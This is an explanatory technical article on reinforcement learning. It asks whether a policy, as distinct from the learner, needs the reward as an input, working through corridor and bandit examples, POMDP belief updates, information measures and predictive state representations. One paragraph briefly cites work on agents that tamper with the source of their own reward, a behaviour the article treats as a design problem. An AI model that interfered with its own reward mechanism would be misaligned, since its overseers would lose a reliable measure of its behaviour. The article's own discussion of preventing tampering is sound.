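# Whether a reinforcement learning agent needs to observe its reward, and how observations can carry the reward implicitly

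## Who receives the reward: the learner and the policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system improves its behaviour by trial and error. The system acts, its surroundings change, and the result is scored with a number called the reward. Over many trials, a training algorithm adjusts the system to increase the total reward. Engineers have used it for board games, robots, choosing web advertisements and much else.

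People usually describe reinforcement learning as giving the reward to "the agent", but an agent has at least two parts, and this wording doesn't specify which of them receives it. The policy is the function that picks the next action based on what the agent has observed. The learner is the training algorithm that changes the policy. The learner needs a score of some kind, but the policy doesn't necessarily need that score as an input, and many working policies never receive it.

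### A robot and two docks

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging dock in each end cell. It starts in cell 3 and makes eight moves, each one cell left or right. A move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Only the right-hand dock has power. Every move that ends on that dock earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

The state is whatever matters about the present situation for what comes next, which here is just the robot's cell. An observation is what the sensors report. With a working position sensor, the observation and the state coincide. The eight moves make up an episode, and the return is the total reward from a given moment on:

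$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows action $a_t$ (many papers write it $r_t$), and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With $\gamma = 1$, a robot that heads straight for the right-hand dock arrives on its second move and collects a total reward of 7.

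A task like this is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how states follow one another and a rule for rewards. The next state and reward must depend only on the present state and action. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, add the usual assumption that the agent can observe the state directly at every step. A good policy for the corridor needs at most the cell number, since it always goes right.

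Suppose a coin flip before each episode now decides which dock has power. The position sensor does not reveal this part of the state, so the task has become a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot can also sense a light that comes on while it charges. If it drives right and the light stays dark in cell 5, the power must be at the left dock. On the way back it passes cell 3 again, where the sensor readings are the same as at the start, but turning right would now be a mistake. A policy that takes in only the current observation cannot tell the two moments apart. The policy needs the history, $h_t = o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t$, or a summary of it, such as the belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. The belief assigns probability one half to each dock at the start, and probability one to the left dock once the light has stayed dark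 on the right. The policy is then a function $\pi(a \mid h)$, which reduces to $\pi(a \mid s)$ when the state is fully observed.

### One reward, two updates

Go back to the easy corridor, where the right-hand dock always has power, and follow the reward through a training step. Policy-gradient methods store the policy as an adjustable function with parameters $\theta$ (in current systems, the weights of a neural network) and push the parameters towards actions that preceded high returns. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, waits for the episode to end and then applies this update for each step $t$, written here without discounting:

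$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The step size $\alpha$ is a small constant. The reward enters through $G_t$, which determines how far the parameters move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one.

Suppose the policy keeps two preferences for each cell, one for left and one for right, and turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. All preferences start at zero, so each direction has probability one half. In its first episode the robot happens to go right every time and earns a return of 7. For cell 3 the gradient is $+\tfrac12$ for the right preference and $-\tfrac12$ for the left. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the right preference rises by 0.35 and the left one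 falls by the same amount, so the probability of going right from cell 3 rises from 0.50 to about 0.67. If the robot had spent the episode at the dead dock, the return would have been 0 and the preferences would not have changed. To fix this, practical versions subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, so that a poor episode makes its actions less likely. Often a second function, the critic, learns that estimate from the rewards, while the policy's inputs stay the same.

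Q-learning takes a less direct route. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, and it revises one entry after every move:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t) \right]$$

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose every entry starts at zero, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The move from cell 3 to cell 4 earns 0 and changes nothing. The move from 4 to 5 earns 1 and raises $Q(4, \text{right})$ to 0.5. In the next episode, the move from 3 to 4 again earns 0, but $Q(3, \text{right})$ rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$ because the update passes value from the dock back one more cell. The policy looks up the entries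 for the current cell and takes the action with the largest, apart from occasional random moves for exploration.

Both methods use the reward to update the parameters, but not as an input to the function that picks the action. If we freeze $\theta$ or the table and disconnect the reward, the robot still drives to its dock as before. Q-learning does revise its table during the episode, so a reward on the second move can change the choice on the third. An observer who treats the learner and policy as one system will therefore see the behaviour respond to reward. But this influence runs through the parameters, and it stops when training stops.

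Planning is different. A planner simulates possible futures with a model of the environment, scores each one with a reward model $\hat R$ (a function that predicts the reward), and carries out the first action of the best:

$$\arg\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+n}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{n} \gamma^k \hat R(\hat s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

Here the agent uses the reward function when it chooses what to do. The blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* proposes this type of agent as a remedy for agents that interfere with the source of their own reward. The designer gives the agent "query access" to the reward function, and the agent uses the current function to evaluate simulated runs of candidate policies. In the post's small world of rocks and diamonds, some locations describe what earns reward. The agent consults that description at the first step, finds that it should collect diamonds, and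 heads for one.

A planner and a trained policy respond differently when the task changes. If the reward moves to the left dock, a planning robot turns round on its next move once $\hat R$ is edited to match, while a Q-learning robot keeps driving right until its learner has processed enough new episodes. The planner does need a function that predicts rewards, but it doesn't need to be given the most recent reward, so a system can contain a reward model without having a reward input.

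### Whether the reward is part of the observation

The literature has no settled convention on whether the policy, as well as the learner, receives the reward. In the section *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook describes an agent that at each time "observes the state of the world" and the reward received, and then acts. This description fits the learner and policy taken together, since Q-learning needs both the state and the reward. If it were read as a list of the policy's inputs, it would include the reward, which the rule "take the largest entry" does not use.

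The textbook illustrates this with an agent that moves around a grid of 25 locations, where a prize may lie in one of four corners and monsters appear at random. A monster damages the agent, and meeting a monster while already damaged brings a penalty. The state records the agent's position, where the prize is, if there is one, and whether the agent is damaged, which gives 250 combinations. It omits the monsters because their appearances don't help predict the future, so the penalty reveals an event that the state does not record. The learner needs the penalty to discover that being damaged is bad, but a policy that already has the state can choose actions without it.

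POMDP definitions tend to leave the reward out of the history. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026), the model includes a reward function, but the policy chooses actions based only on observations and past actions. The policy in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) depends on the same inputs. In *Generalized Object Search* (2023), the environment returns an observation and a reward after each action, but the history omits the reward. Omitting it makes some sense when planning with a known model, because the planner can compute expected rewards from its belief. By contrast, *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) builds the history from triples of observation, action and reward, and its policy conditions on all of them.

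Other papers make the reward part of the observation or a function of it. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) treats the reward as "just a component of the observation" and drops the separate reward function. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021), the reward is a function of the observation, so a history can omit rewards without losing information, since anyone who knows the function can compute them from the observations.

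These differences are sometimes only notational, but they can also change the best achievable score. If the corridor with the coin flip has no charging light, the reward depends on a hidden state that no sensor detects. When the history includes rewards, the robot can drive to one end and learn from the first reward there which end has power. It then stays and earns 7, or crosses the corridor and earns 3, for an average of 5. When the history excludes rewards, the robot can do no better than choose an end and stay there, earning 7 or nothing, for an average of 3.5. The corridor and the reward function are the same in both cases, and only the definition of $h$ differs. With the light restored, both robots average 5, because the light is an implicit reward that carries the same information without the number. Anyone who uses a result about "the optimal policy" of a POMDP should therefore check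 what the history contains.

At the far end from REINFORCE stands AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an optimal agent for an unknown environment. As *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes it, AIXI acts in cycles, and in each one the environment supplies an observation, such as a camera image, together with a real-valued reward. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes the pair as one percept, $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, and has AIXI choose the action with the highest expected future reward. One step at a time, the rule comes to this:

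$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q(h,a), \qquad Q(h,a) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h) \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a) \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(hae, a') \right]$$

Here $Q(h,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ after history $h$, $r$ is the reward inside percept $e$, and $hae$ is the history with that action and percept added. $\nu$ ranges over a universal class of possible environments, such as all those that a computer program could in a certain sense approximate. Each environment has a weight $w_\nu$ that favours short descriptions and depends on the history so far. For each candidate action, the formula averages the total reward over all possible futures until the end of the agent's lifetime, assuming that the agent takes the best action after each percept. $Q$ is zero after the lifetime ends.

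AIXI uses past rewards, which are part of its percepts, to update the weights it gives to possible environments. It learns through this reweighting and has no separate learner that edits parameters. It also uses predicted future rewards, which are the terms summed in the square brackets of its equation. If the percepts did not include reward, there would be nothing to sum. The policies in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a step towards a version of AIXI that can be run, also map histories that include rewards to actions.

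"Reinforcement learning agent" can mean a policy that has never taken in a reward, or a formula that computes every action from rewards. The choice of words does not settle the further dispute over what trained policies come to pursue. The confusion probably arises because, as Abel and colleagues point out, there is a standard mathematical model of an environment (the MDP or one of its relatives) but none of an agent. They note that Q-learning is one example of the logic an agent might follow, not a general account of what an agent is. Without such an account, each author draws the line between learner and policy wherever it suits the problem at hand.

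### Who should compute it

A more radical position is that the environment should not give out rewards at all. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, has argued in a note that the agent should translate its observations into reward. The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* makes a similar case from biology. Animals have no direct access to the world. Their brains receive electrical impulses and infer the rest, including colour, which is not a property of photons but something the brain constructs. The post argues that an agent must likewise infer reward from changes in the world, so the mechanism that produces reward belongs in the agent.

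In the standard account, the mechanism that computes the reward is outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could rewrite its reward would have no task left. This seems right, but it concerns what the agent can control more than where the reward is computed. Under that account, an animal or a robot may still compute rewards inside its own body. If fixed code on board the robot turns "light on" into a 1, Goldberg's picture holds, and so does the requirement that the policy cannot tamper with the code.

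His picture does require that the observations be sufficient to work out the reward. In the corridor without the light, no on-board code could do this, because nothing that reaches the robot depends on which dock has power. The same is true when a score depends on facts only the designer can check. In such cases the reward has to come from outside, or the learner has to manage without it.

### Three questions for the designer

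The two updates above can run as written if the learner gets the reward. If it gets the reward only occasionally, or never, something else has to supply the missing term in the formula.

The learner can receive every reward even if the policy never gets the reward as an input, as with both robots in the easy corridor. A policy can also get the reward as an input after its parameters have been frozen for good. If training has taught it to, such a policy can turn round when it receives a reward of 0 in cell 5.

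The reward may no longer be available after training. A manufacturer might train the robot in a workshop where a meter on each dock reports the current, then sell it to customers whose docks have no meter. A frozen policy that never used the meter behaves as it did before. A learner meant to keep improving in the customer's corridor no longer receives the reward signal it needs to do so, although its current policy still runs. If the policy used the meter reading as an input and the robot has no charging light, the policy no longer has any input that shows which dock is live.

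## Deciding whether the policy needs the reward as an input

The dock meter in the workshop is useful to a robot only if the robot has no charging light, although the task and the rewards are the same either way. Without the light, the meter gives the policy information it could not otherwise work out. The general rule for such cases uses the value of a policy, which means its expected return.

- Adding a reward input cannot lower the best value that a policy can achieve.
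- It cannot raise that value either if two conditions hold. Given the rest of the history, the rewards must carry no further information about the hidden state, and the objective must be an ordinary sum of rewards, discounted or not.

### Why the rule holds

Write $h_t^r$ for the history $h_t$ with the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_t$ included. Any policy that works from $h_t$ also works from $h_t^r$, since it can ignore the extra numbers. The policies without a reward input are therefore a subset of the policies with one, and the best member of the larger set is at least as good:

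$$\max_{\pi(a \mid h^r)} V_\pi \;\ge\; \max_{\pi(a \mid h)} V_\pi$$

At any step, the total reward is what the agent has already earned plus what it will earn from now on. No action can change what it has already earned, so when the objective is a plain sum, the best action is the one with the highest expected future reward, regardless of the amount earned so far. If the designer instead wanted the best chance of earning at least 6 in total, the best action could depend on whether the robot had already earned 5 or 0.

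The next step is to ask what the future part depends on. In a POMDP, the past affects what comes next only through the current state. The policy doesn't know this state, but it can form the belief $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t^r)$. On the last move of an episode, the expected reward of action $a$ is

$$\sum_s b_t(s)\, R(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the average reward for that action in that state. The belief therefore determines which action is best. One move earlier, the belief determines the expected reward of each action and how likely each possible next belief is. The value of acting well from the next belief onwards comes from the calculation for the last move. So the belief determines the best action here too, and the same reasoning can be repeated back to the start of the episode. (For a task that never ends, discounting makes the distant future negligible and the conclusion still holds.)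 The history matters only through the belief, which is why the belief is called a sufficient statistic for the history, a result that *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) treats as well known.

Now suppose that the rewards add nothing to the belief:

$$P(s_t \mid h_t^r) = P(s_t \mid h_t) \quad \text{for every history that can occur}$$

A policy without the reward input can then compute the same belief as a policy with it and choose the same action, so the two maxima are equal.

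*Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) states the result for any summary of the history. The best policy that uses a summary does at most as well as the best policy that uses the whole history, and it does equally well if the summary never merges two histories that imply different beliefs. A history with the rewards deleted is one such summary, so removing rewards from the policy's input can't improve the best achievable performance, and doesn't reduce it if the rest of the history already determines the belief.

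The condition on the belief is sufficient but not necessary. A reward can reveal part of the hidden state that no later decision depends on, or reveal useful information too late to act on. If the robot in the corridor with the coin flip had only two moves, the reward on arrival at a dock would show which dock was live, but no moves would remain, so the reward input would improve the belief without changing the value. To justify a reward input, a designer needs to show that the rewards carry extra information and that some later choice could depend on it.

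The rule also concerns the best possible policy, which may differ from the one that training finds. Bertran and colleagues studied agents that train on a finite set of game levels and then face new ones. The agents' histories include rewards, and a policy can use the history to identify the training level and follow a route that suits only that level. They prove that the best policy for the training levels can do worse than a more general policy across the full range of levels. A reward input gives the policy one more clue for this kind of memorisation, so a redundant input isn't always harmless in practice.

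### A fully observed task with a fixed reward function

In an MDP, the belief puts probability one on the observed state, so the reward can't make it more certain. By the rule, the policy therefore doesn't need the reward as an input. It doesn't need memory either, because every MDP has an optimal policy that uses only the current state (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2022, *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*).

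Noise in the rewards does not change this. Suppose the live dock in the easy corridor gives a reward of either 0 or 2 on each move, with equal probability, instead of a steady 1. The robot arrives in cell 5 and receives 0. Each reward is drawn independently, so the 0 does not help predict the next one. Staying still earns an average of 1 per move, as before, and leaving earns less. A policy that responded to the 0 by driving away would abandon a good dock about half the time.

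The trained policy gains nothing from observing the rewards, but the learner needs them because it starts with no information about the reward in cell 5. Noise makes this reward harder to learn. In the Q-learning update with $\alpha = 0.5$, each reward of 0 or 2 would move the entry for cell 5 far down or up, so the learner needs a smaller step size and more episodes to average out the noise.

The argument requires a fixed reward function. It does not apply to the corridor with the coin flip, where the position sensor leaves out part of the state, or to a dock that sometimes breaks down. A designer who is unsure whether the observations cover everything relevant has some reason to include the reward as an input, but the policy will learn to respond to a breakdown only if breakdowns occur in training.

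### Two arms and a lamp

A two-armed bandit shows how much a reward input can help a policy. At the start of each episode, a fair coin flip picks one arm. Every pull of that arm gives a reward of 1, and every pull of the other gives 0. The policy gets ten pulls per episode.

A policy that observes only its own past actions earns 5 per episode on average, whatever pattern of pulls it follows. The coin picks each arm with probability ½, so every pull earns ½ on average. Always pulling the left arm earns 10 in half the episodes and 0 in the rest, while alternating between the arms earns exactly 5 every time.

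More training does not help this policy. Even with every reward from a million episodes, the learner can find out only that each arm gives reward in half of them. If the left arm gave reward in every episode, the learner would discover this, and the trained policy would pull left and earn 10 without any inputs. But a new coin flip decides which arm gives reward in each episode, so the useful information arrives during the episode, when only the policy can act on it.

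Now give the policy the reward as an input, together with a memory of what it has done. The first pull is still a guess and earns ½ on average. Its reward settles which arm pays: after a 1 the policy stays with the same arm, and after a 0 it switches. The other nine pulls all earn 1:

$$\tfrac12 + 9 \times 1 = 9.5$$

No policy without advance knowledge of the coin flip can do better, because no policy can do better than chance on the first pull.

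Finally, disconnect the reward input and fit the machine with a lamp that lights exactly when a pull pays. The policy keeps its memory, stays after a light, switches after a dark pull, and again earns 9.5. The lamp is an implicit reward, like the robot's charging light, and reconnecting the reward input adds nothing. (If the lamp sometimes failed, the reward input would regain part of its value.)

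A buzzer that sounded only on losing pulls would work as well as the lamp. The policy doesn't have to represent reward itself, as long as training has linked the signal to the action that should follow it. The learner does need the actual rewards during training, because without them it couldn't tell whether the lamp marks a win or a loss.

### Putting the reward into the belief update

Planners that keep an explicit belief revise it after each action with Bayes' rule. The standard update uses the action and the new observation. To use the reward as well, we multiply in one more factor:

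$$b'(s') \;\propto\; \sum_s b(s)\, T(s' \mid s,a)\, O(o \mid s',a)\, P(r \mid s,a,s')$$

Here $T$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, $O$ is the probability of the observation, and $P$ is the probability of the reward. The sign $\propto$ means we divide the results by their sum so that the new belief adds up to one.

On the two-armed machine, the hidden state is which arm pays, and it stays the same throughout an episode. Each arm has probability ½ at the start. Suppose there is no lamp, and the policy pulls left and receives 1. The reward factor is 1 if the left arm pays and 0 if the right arm pays, so the belief in "left" rises to 1. With the perfect lamp, the observation factor is already 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". The reward factor has the same values, so multiplying by it doesn't change the belief.

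More generally, the reward factor cancels out whenever it is the same for every transition that is possible given the belief and the observation. A designer with a written model can therefore check one step at a time whether the reward is redundant.

The formula assumes that the observation and the reward are independent given $s$, $a$ and $s'$. This holds when these three determine the reward, as they do here. It fails if payments are random and the lamp shows each one. Suppose the good arm pays with probability 0.8 and the bad arm with probability 0.2. One payment from the left arm should raise the belief in "left" from 0.5 to 0.8. An update that multiplies in both the lamp and the reward counts the same evidence twice and raises the belief to $0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) \approx 0.94$. The correct update uses the joint probability $P(o, r \mid s, a, s')$.

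Izadi and Precup (2005) proposed using the reward to update the belief state in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, because the usual update ignores reward information that can help identify the hidden state. They tested the method with exact and approximate planners on several standard POMDP problems and reported that it could speed up planning and improve the solutions. Izadi's doctoral thesis, *On Knowledge Representation and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2007), gives detailed results for five problems. In three (line4-2goals, network and coffee), the rewards carry information that the observations lack. In 4x4grid, the rewards and observations carry the same information, and in shuttle, the rewards add information only after certain actions.

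Izadi first ran the same random policy for 100 steps with each kind of update, measuring uncertainty as the entropy of the belief. Entropy is zero when the belief assigns all probability to one state and highest when all states are equally likely. In the three problems with informative rewards, entropy was considerably lower when the update used the rewards. Using them made no noticeable difference in the other two.

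In the planning results below, "exact value" is the best achievable expected return from a uniform starting belief over a long horizon, computed by an exact planner with a five-hour limit. "Simulated return" is the average return of a policy from an approximate planner, which plans for only a sample of beliefs.

| Problem | States | Possible observations | Exact value, without and with rewards in the belief | Simulated return, without and with |
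|---|---|---|---|---|
| line4-2goals | 4 | 1 | 0.466 and 0.466 | 1.24 and 0.48 |
| network | 7 | 2 | 293.2 and 340.2 | 240.6 and 352.9 |
| coffee | 32 | 3 | unsolved and 0.00 | −1.92 and −0.97 |
| shuttle | 8 | 5 | unsolved in both cases | 32.95 and 32.96 |
| 4x4grid | 16 | 2 | 1.209 and 1.209 | 3.73 and 3.75 |

The reward input is most clearly useful in Network, where it raises the exact value by 16%. In 4x4grid, as the rule predicts for a redundant reward input, the exact value stays the same and the planner takes about 16% longer because it has more combinations of observation and reward to consider. In coffee, the extra information from rewards let the exact planner reach the same value roughly 450 times faster with a horizon of ten steps.

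Extra information about the state isn't enough to justify a reward input. Line4-2goals has only one observation, which reveals nothing about the state, while the rewards greatly reduce uncertainty about it. Yet the best achievable value from the uniform belief is the same with or without the reward input.

Two of Izadi's results fall when the belief includes rewards. The simulated return in line4-2goals drops from 1.24 to 0.48, and the exact value over ten steps in shuttle drops from 11.97 to 11.24. By the first half of the rule, the true optimum cannot fall, because a planner can always ignore extra information. The line4-2goals result could come from the approximate planner or the simulation setup. The shuttle result is harder to explain, because the planner was supposed to be exact. Izadi attributes differences of this kind to the different sets of beliefs in the two models, but that would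 explain only a rise. An error in the calculation or a mismatch between the two models seems more likely.

### What the policy will receive in use

The policy gets these gains only if it receives the reward when it acts. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, object to treating rewards as observations for this reason. They see the reward in a POMDP as a way to rank behaviours by how well they solve the task, not as part of the environment in the way that states and observations are. They point out that designers often have rewards during offline training but not when the agent is in use. An agent that observes its rewards can also use them to infer the hidden state, and they argue that the usual POMDP problem does not allow this.

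The rule works with either convention, but the practical warning seems right. A score of 9.5 from a policy with a reward input is no evidence of how well a policy would do on a two-armed machine that shows it nothing. The designer has to decide which inputs the policy will have in use before computing the best achievable value, and then compare policies that have the same inputs.

### Common types of problem

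A bandit is a problem like the two-armed machine, in which actions earn rewards but do not otherwise change the situation. If the arms stay the same between episodes, the learner can find the best arm once, and the policy doesn't need the reward. The policy does need it if the arms change, because it then has to find the best arm again in each episode, which is a small case of meta-reinforcement learning.

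Ni and colleagues describe meta-reinforcement learning as a POMDP in which part of the reward function, or less often of the rules by which states change, is hidden and stays fixed within an episode. Policies in such work typically take past rewards as input. If the input also identifies the task, the hidden part becomes visible and the problem becomes an MDP. On the two-armed machine, a policy that could see a label on the paying arm could earn 10 without a reward input or a lamp.

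Their survey of typical inputs broadly fits the rule. Work on robustness and on generalisation to new environments usually leaves rewards out of the policy's inputs. In these problems, the hidden part mostly affects how states change, which observations can often reveal. Work on delayed rewards usually leaves them out too. A delayed reward depends on earlier observations and actions, which a policy with memory already has. On their own benchmarks, Ni and colleagues found that the best settings included the reward input for meta-reinforcement learning but not for a set of standard POMDP tasks.

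The table assumes that the learner has to discover from experience what earns reward. A planner that already has the reward function doesn't need to observe rewards unless they would improve its belief.

| Problem | Does the learner need the reward? | Does the policy need it as an input? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with the same arms in every episode | Yes | No | Training identifies the best arm, and the trained policy always pulls it. |
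| Bandit with arms redrawn for each episode | Yes | Yes, unless an observation such as the perfect lamp carries the same information | The policy has to find the best arm within the episode. |
| MDP with a fixed reward function | Yes | No, even if the rewards are noisy | The observation already gives the state, so past rewards cannot improve the choice of action. |
| POMDP | Yes | Only if the rewards carry extra information about the hidden state and a later choice depends on it | The best action depends on the history only through the belief. |
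| Meta-reinforcement learning | Yes, across the training tasks | Usually, unless the observations or a label identify the task | The reward function is typically part of the hidden state. |
| Non-linear objective over several rewards, such as the smaller of two totals | Yes, each reward separately | Usually, as running totals or as observations from which it can compute them, even in an MDP | The best action can depend on how much of each reward the agent has already earned. |

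## Measuring how much the observations say about the reward

On the two-armed machine, a reward input adds 4.5 to the expected total when there is no lamp, and nothing when the lamp is perfect. Most real sensors fall between these extremes. A designer with such a sensor needs to know how much of the reward it already reveals and how much the policy would gain from observing the rest, and these two quantities can be very different.

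### Bits of reward

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a reward $R$ it is

$$H(R) = -\sum_r P(r)\log_2 P(r)$$

The first pull pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its reward has an entropy of 1 bit. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the policy receives an observation $O$:

$$H(R \mid O) = -\sum_o P(o) \sum_r P(r \mid o)\log_2 P(r \mid o)$$

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

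$$I(R;O) = H(R) - H(R \mid O)$$

The mutual information $I(R; O)$ between the reward $R$ and the observation $O$ is zero if the two are independent, and it equals the reward's entropy $H(R)$ if the observation determines the reward. $O$ can stand for a single sensor reading or a whole history.

Now replace the perfect lamp with one that is right 80% of the time. It lights after 80% of winning pulls and 20% of losing pulls, and its errors are independent of each other. If the lamp lights after the first pull, the pull paid with probability 0.8. If it stays dark, the pull paid with probability 0.2. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is

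$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

The lamp therefore carries about 0.28 bits of the reward's 1 bit of information. By this measure alone, it looks like a poor substitute for a reward input.

### Ten pulls with a noisy lamp

To measure how much the lamp helps, consider a policy that remembers its pulls and the lamp readings but has no reward input. Each reading favors one of the arms. After a left pull, a lit lamp favors left and a dark lamp favors right. Whichever arm the policy pulls, the reading favors the correct arm with probability 0.8. Every pull is equally informative, so the policy never has to give up expected reward to learn more. Its best strategy is to pull the arm that more readings have favored and to choose either arm in a tie.

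After one reading, the policy picks the paying arm with probability 0.8. After two readings, both votes are correct with probability 0.64, and they disagree with probability 0.32, in which case the policy guesses:

$$0.64 + \tfrac12 \times 0.32 = 0.8$$

After three readings, it needs at least two correct votes:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The same calculation gives the remaining pulls. The table also lists how much information the readings carry in total about which arm pays.

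| Pull | Lamp readings so far | Information about the paying arm (bits) | Chance of pulling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.896 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.942 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.942 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.967 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.980 |

The last column adds up to an expected total of about 8.69. A policy with no lamp and no reward input earns 5, and a policy with the reward input earns 9.5. The noisy lamp therefore captures

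$$\frac{8.69 - 5}{9.5 - 5} \approx 82\%$$

of the gain from observing the reward, although each reading carries only 28% of the bits.

Part of the explanation is that the readings accumulate. They all concern the same hidden fact, and by the last pull the policy has 0.92 of the 1 bit it needs. The other part is that the value of information isn't proportional to its quantity. Consider a single choice with payoffs between 0 and 1, and an observation that carries $I$ bits about the hidden state. Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on the distance between two probability distributions, implies that the observation can raise the expected payoff by at most

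$$\sqrt{\frac{I \ln 2}{2}}$$

Because the limit depends on the square root of the information, even a small amount of information can be valuable. For 0.28 bits the limit is 0.31, and the first lamp reading comes close to it by raising the chance of a correct pull from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3. A lamp that is right only 60% of the time carries 0.03 bits per reading, but its first reading still raises the chance to 0.6.

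Information can also fail to improve the next choice. The second reading of the 80% lamp adds 0.18 bits, but the chance of a correct pull stays at 0.8. If the second reading agrees with the first, the policy makes the same choice as before. If it disagrees, the readings are tied and the policy can only guess. The extra information helps one pull later, when a third reading can break the tie.

### Information about the reward and information for the decision

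A low $I(R;O)$ is sometimes harmless. The noisy dock gives a reward of 0 or 2 at random, which amounts to 1 bit of information. The robot's position sensor carries none of that bit, but the robot loses nothing because the bit is pure noise.

A high value can be just as misleading. Suppose the two-armed machine has no lamp but adds a bonus to every payment. The bonus is one of eight equally likely multiples of 10, and a screen displays it after each pull. The total reward now has 4 bits of entropy, 3 from the bonus and 1 from the arm. The screen carries 3 of them, or 75%. But the bonus is the same whichever arm the policy pulls, so the screen doesn't help the policy choose, and it captures none of the gain from observing the reward.

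The more useful quantity is the information that past rewards would add about the hidden state, given the history the policy already has:

$$I(r_{1:t}; s_t \mid h_t) = H(s_t \mid h_t) - H(s_t \mid h_t, r_{1:t})$$

After one pull, this is 1 bit for the machine with the bonus screen and 0.72 bits for the noisy lamp. For the noisy dock it is always zero. When it is zero at every step, a policy that maximises an ordinary sum of rewards doesn't need the reward input. When it is positive, the input may still not help, for instance if the rewards reveal the state only after the last useful move. To determine whether the input helps, we have to compare the best value with it to the best value without it.

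### When a summary of the history loses the reward

These calculations assume that the policy uses its full history. In practice, a policy usually uses a summary of that history, such as the state of a recurrent network, and this summary is often trained to predict observations. It can predict every observation perfectly and still leave out information about the reward that the full history contains.

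A predictive state representation (PSR) describes a system without referring to hidden states, using only the probabilities of future observations. Its basic unit is the test, a sequence of future actions and observations. The probability of a test is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. If the system has finitely many hidden states, a finite set of core tests is enough to describe it, because the probability of every other test is a weighted sum of theirs.

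Suppose a delivery robot drives between a house and a depot. It picks up a parcel whenever it arrives at the depot, and its sensor reports only its location. There are three states: at the house with a parcel, at the house without one, and at the depot. The robot can *wait* or *drive*. Waiting at the house with a parcel delivers the parcel and gives a reward of 1. Everything else gives 0.

Each test has an outcome vector, which lists the probability of the test from each state. In the order above, "wait and observe the house" has the vector $(1,1,0)$, and "wait and observe the depot" has $(0,0,1)$. These are the two core tests. No longer test adds anything, because the robot's location and its actions determine every later observation, with or without a parcel. Put the core outcome vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$, and put the rewards in a matrix $R$ with one row per state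 and one column per action:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column of $R$ is for waiting and the second is for driving. The PSR summarises the history as $p^\top = b^\top U$, where $b$ is the belief.

Baisero and Amato asked when a linear function of this summary can reproduce the rewards. The true expected rewards are $b^\top R$. A linear function with weights $W$ gives $p^\top W = b^\top U W$. The two agree for every belief if and only if $UW = R$, which means that every column of $R$ must lie in the span of the core outcome vectors (it must be a weighted sum of them). For the delivery robot, any weighted sum has the form

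$$x\,(1,1,0) + y\,(0,0,1) = (x, x, y)$$

The "wait" column is $(1,0,0)$, so $x$ would have to be both 1 and 0, and the condition fails. If waiting at the house always earned 1, with or without a parcel, the column would be $(1,1,0)$ and the condition would hold.

No function of the summary, linear or non-linear, can give the correct reward in both house states, because the summary is the same in both while the reward differs. Baisero and Amato prove the general point with a system that has only one possible observation. Every test then has probability 1 and the summary never changes, but the agent's actions can still change the state and the expected reward.

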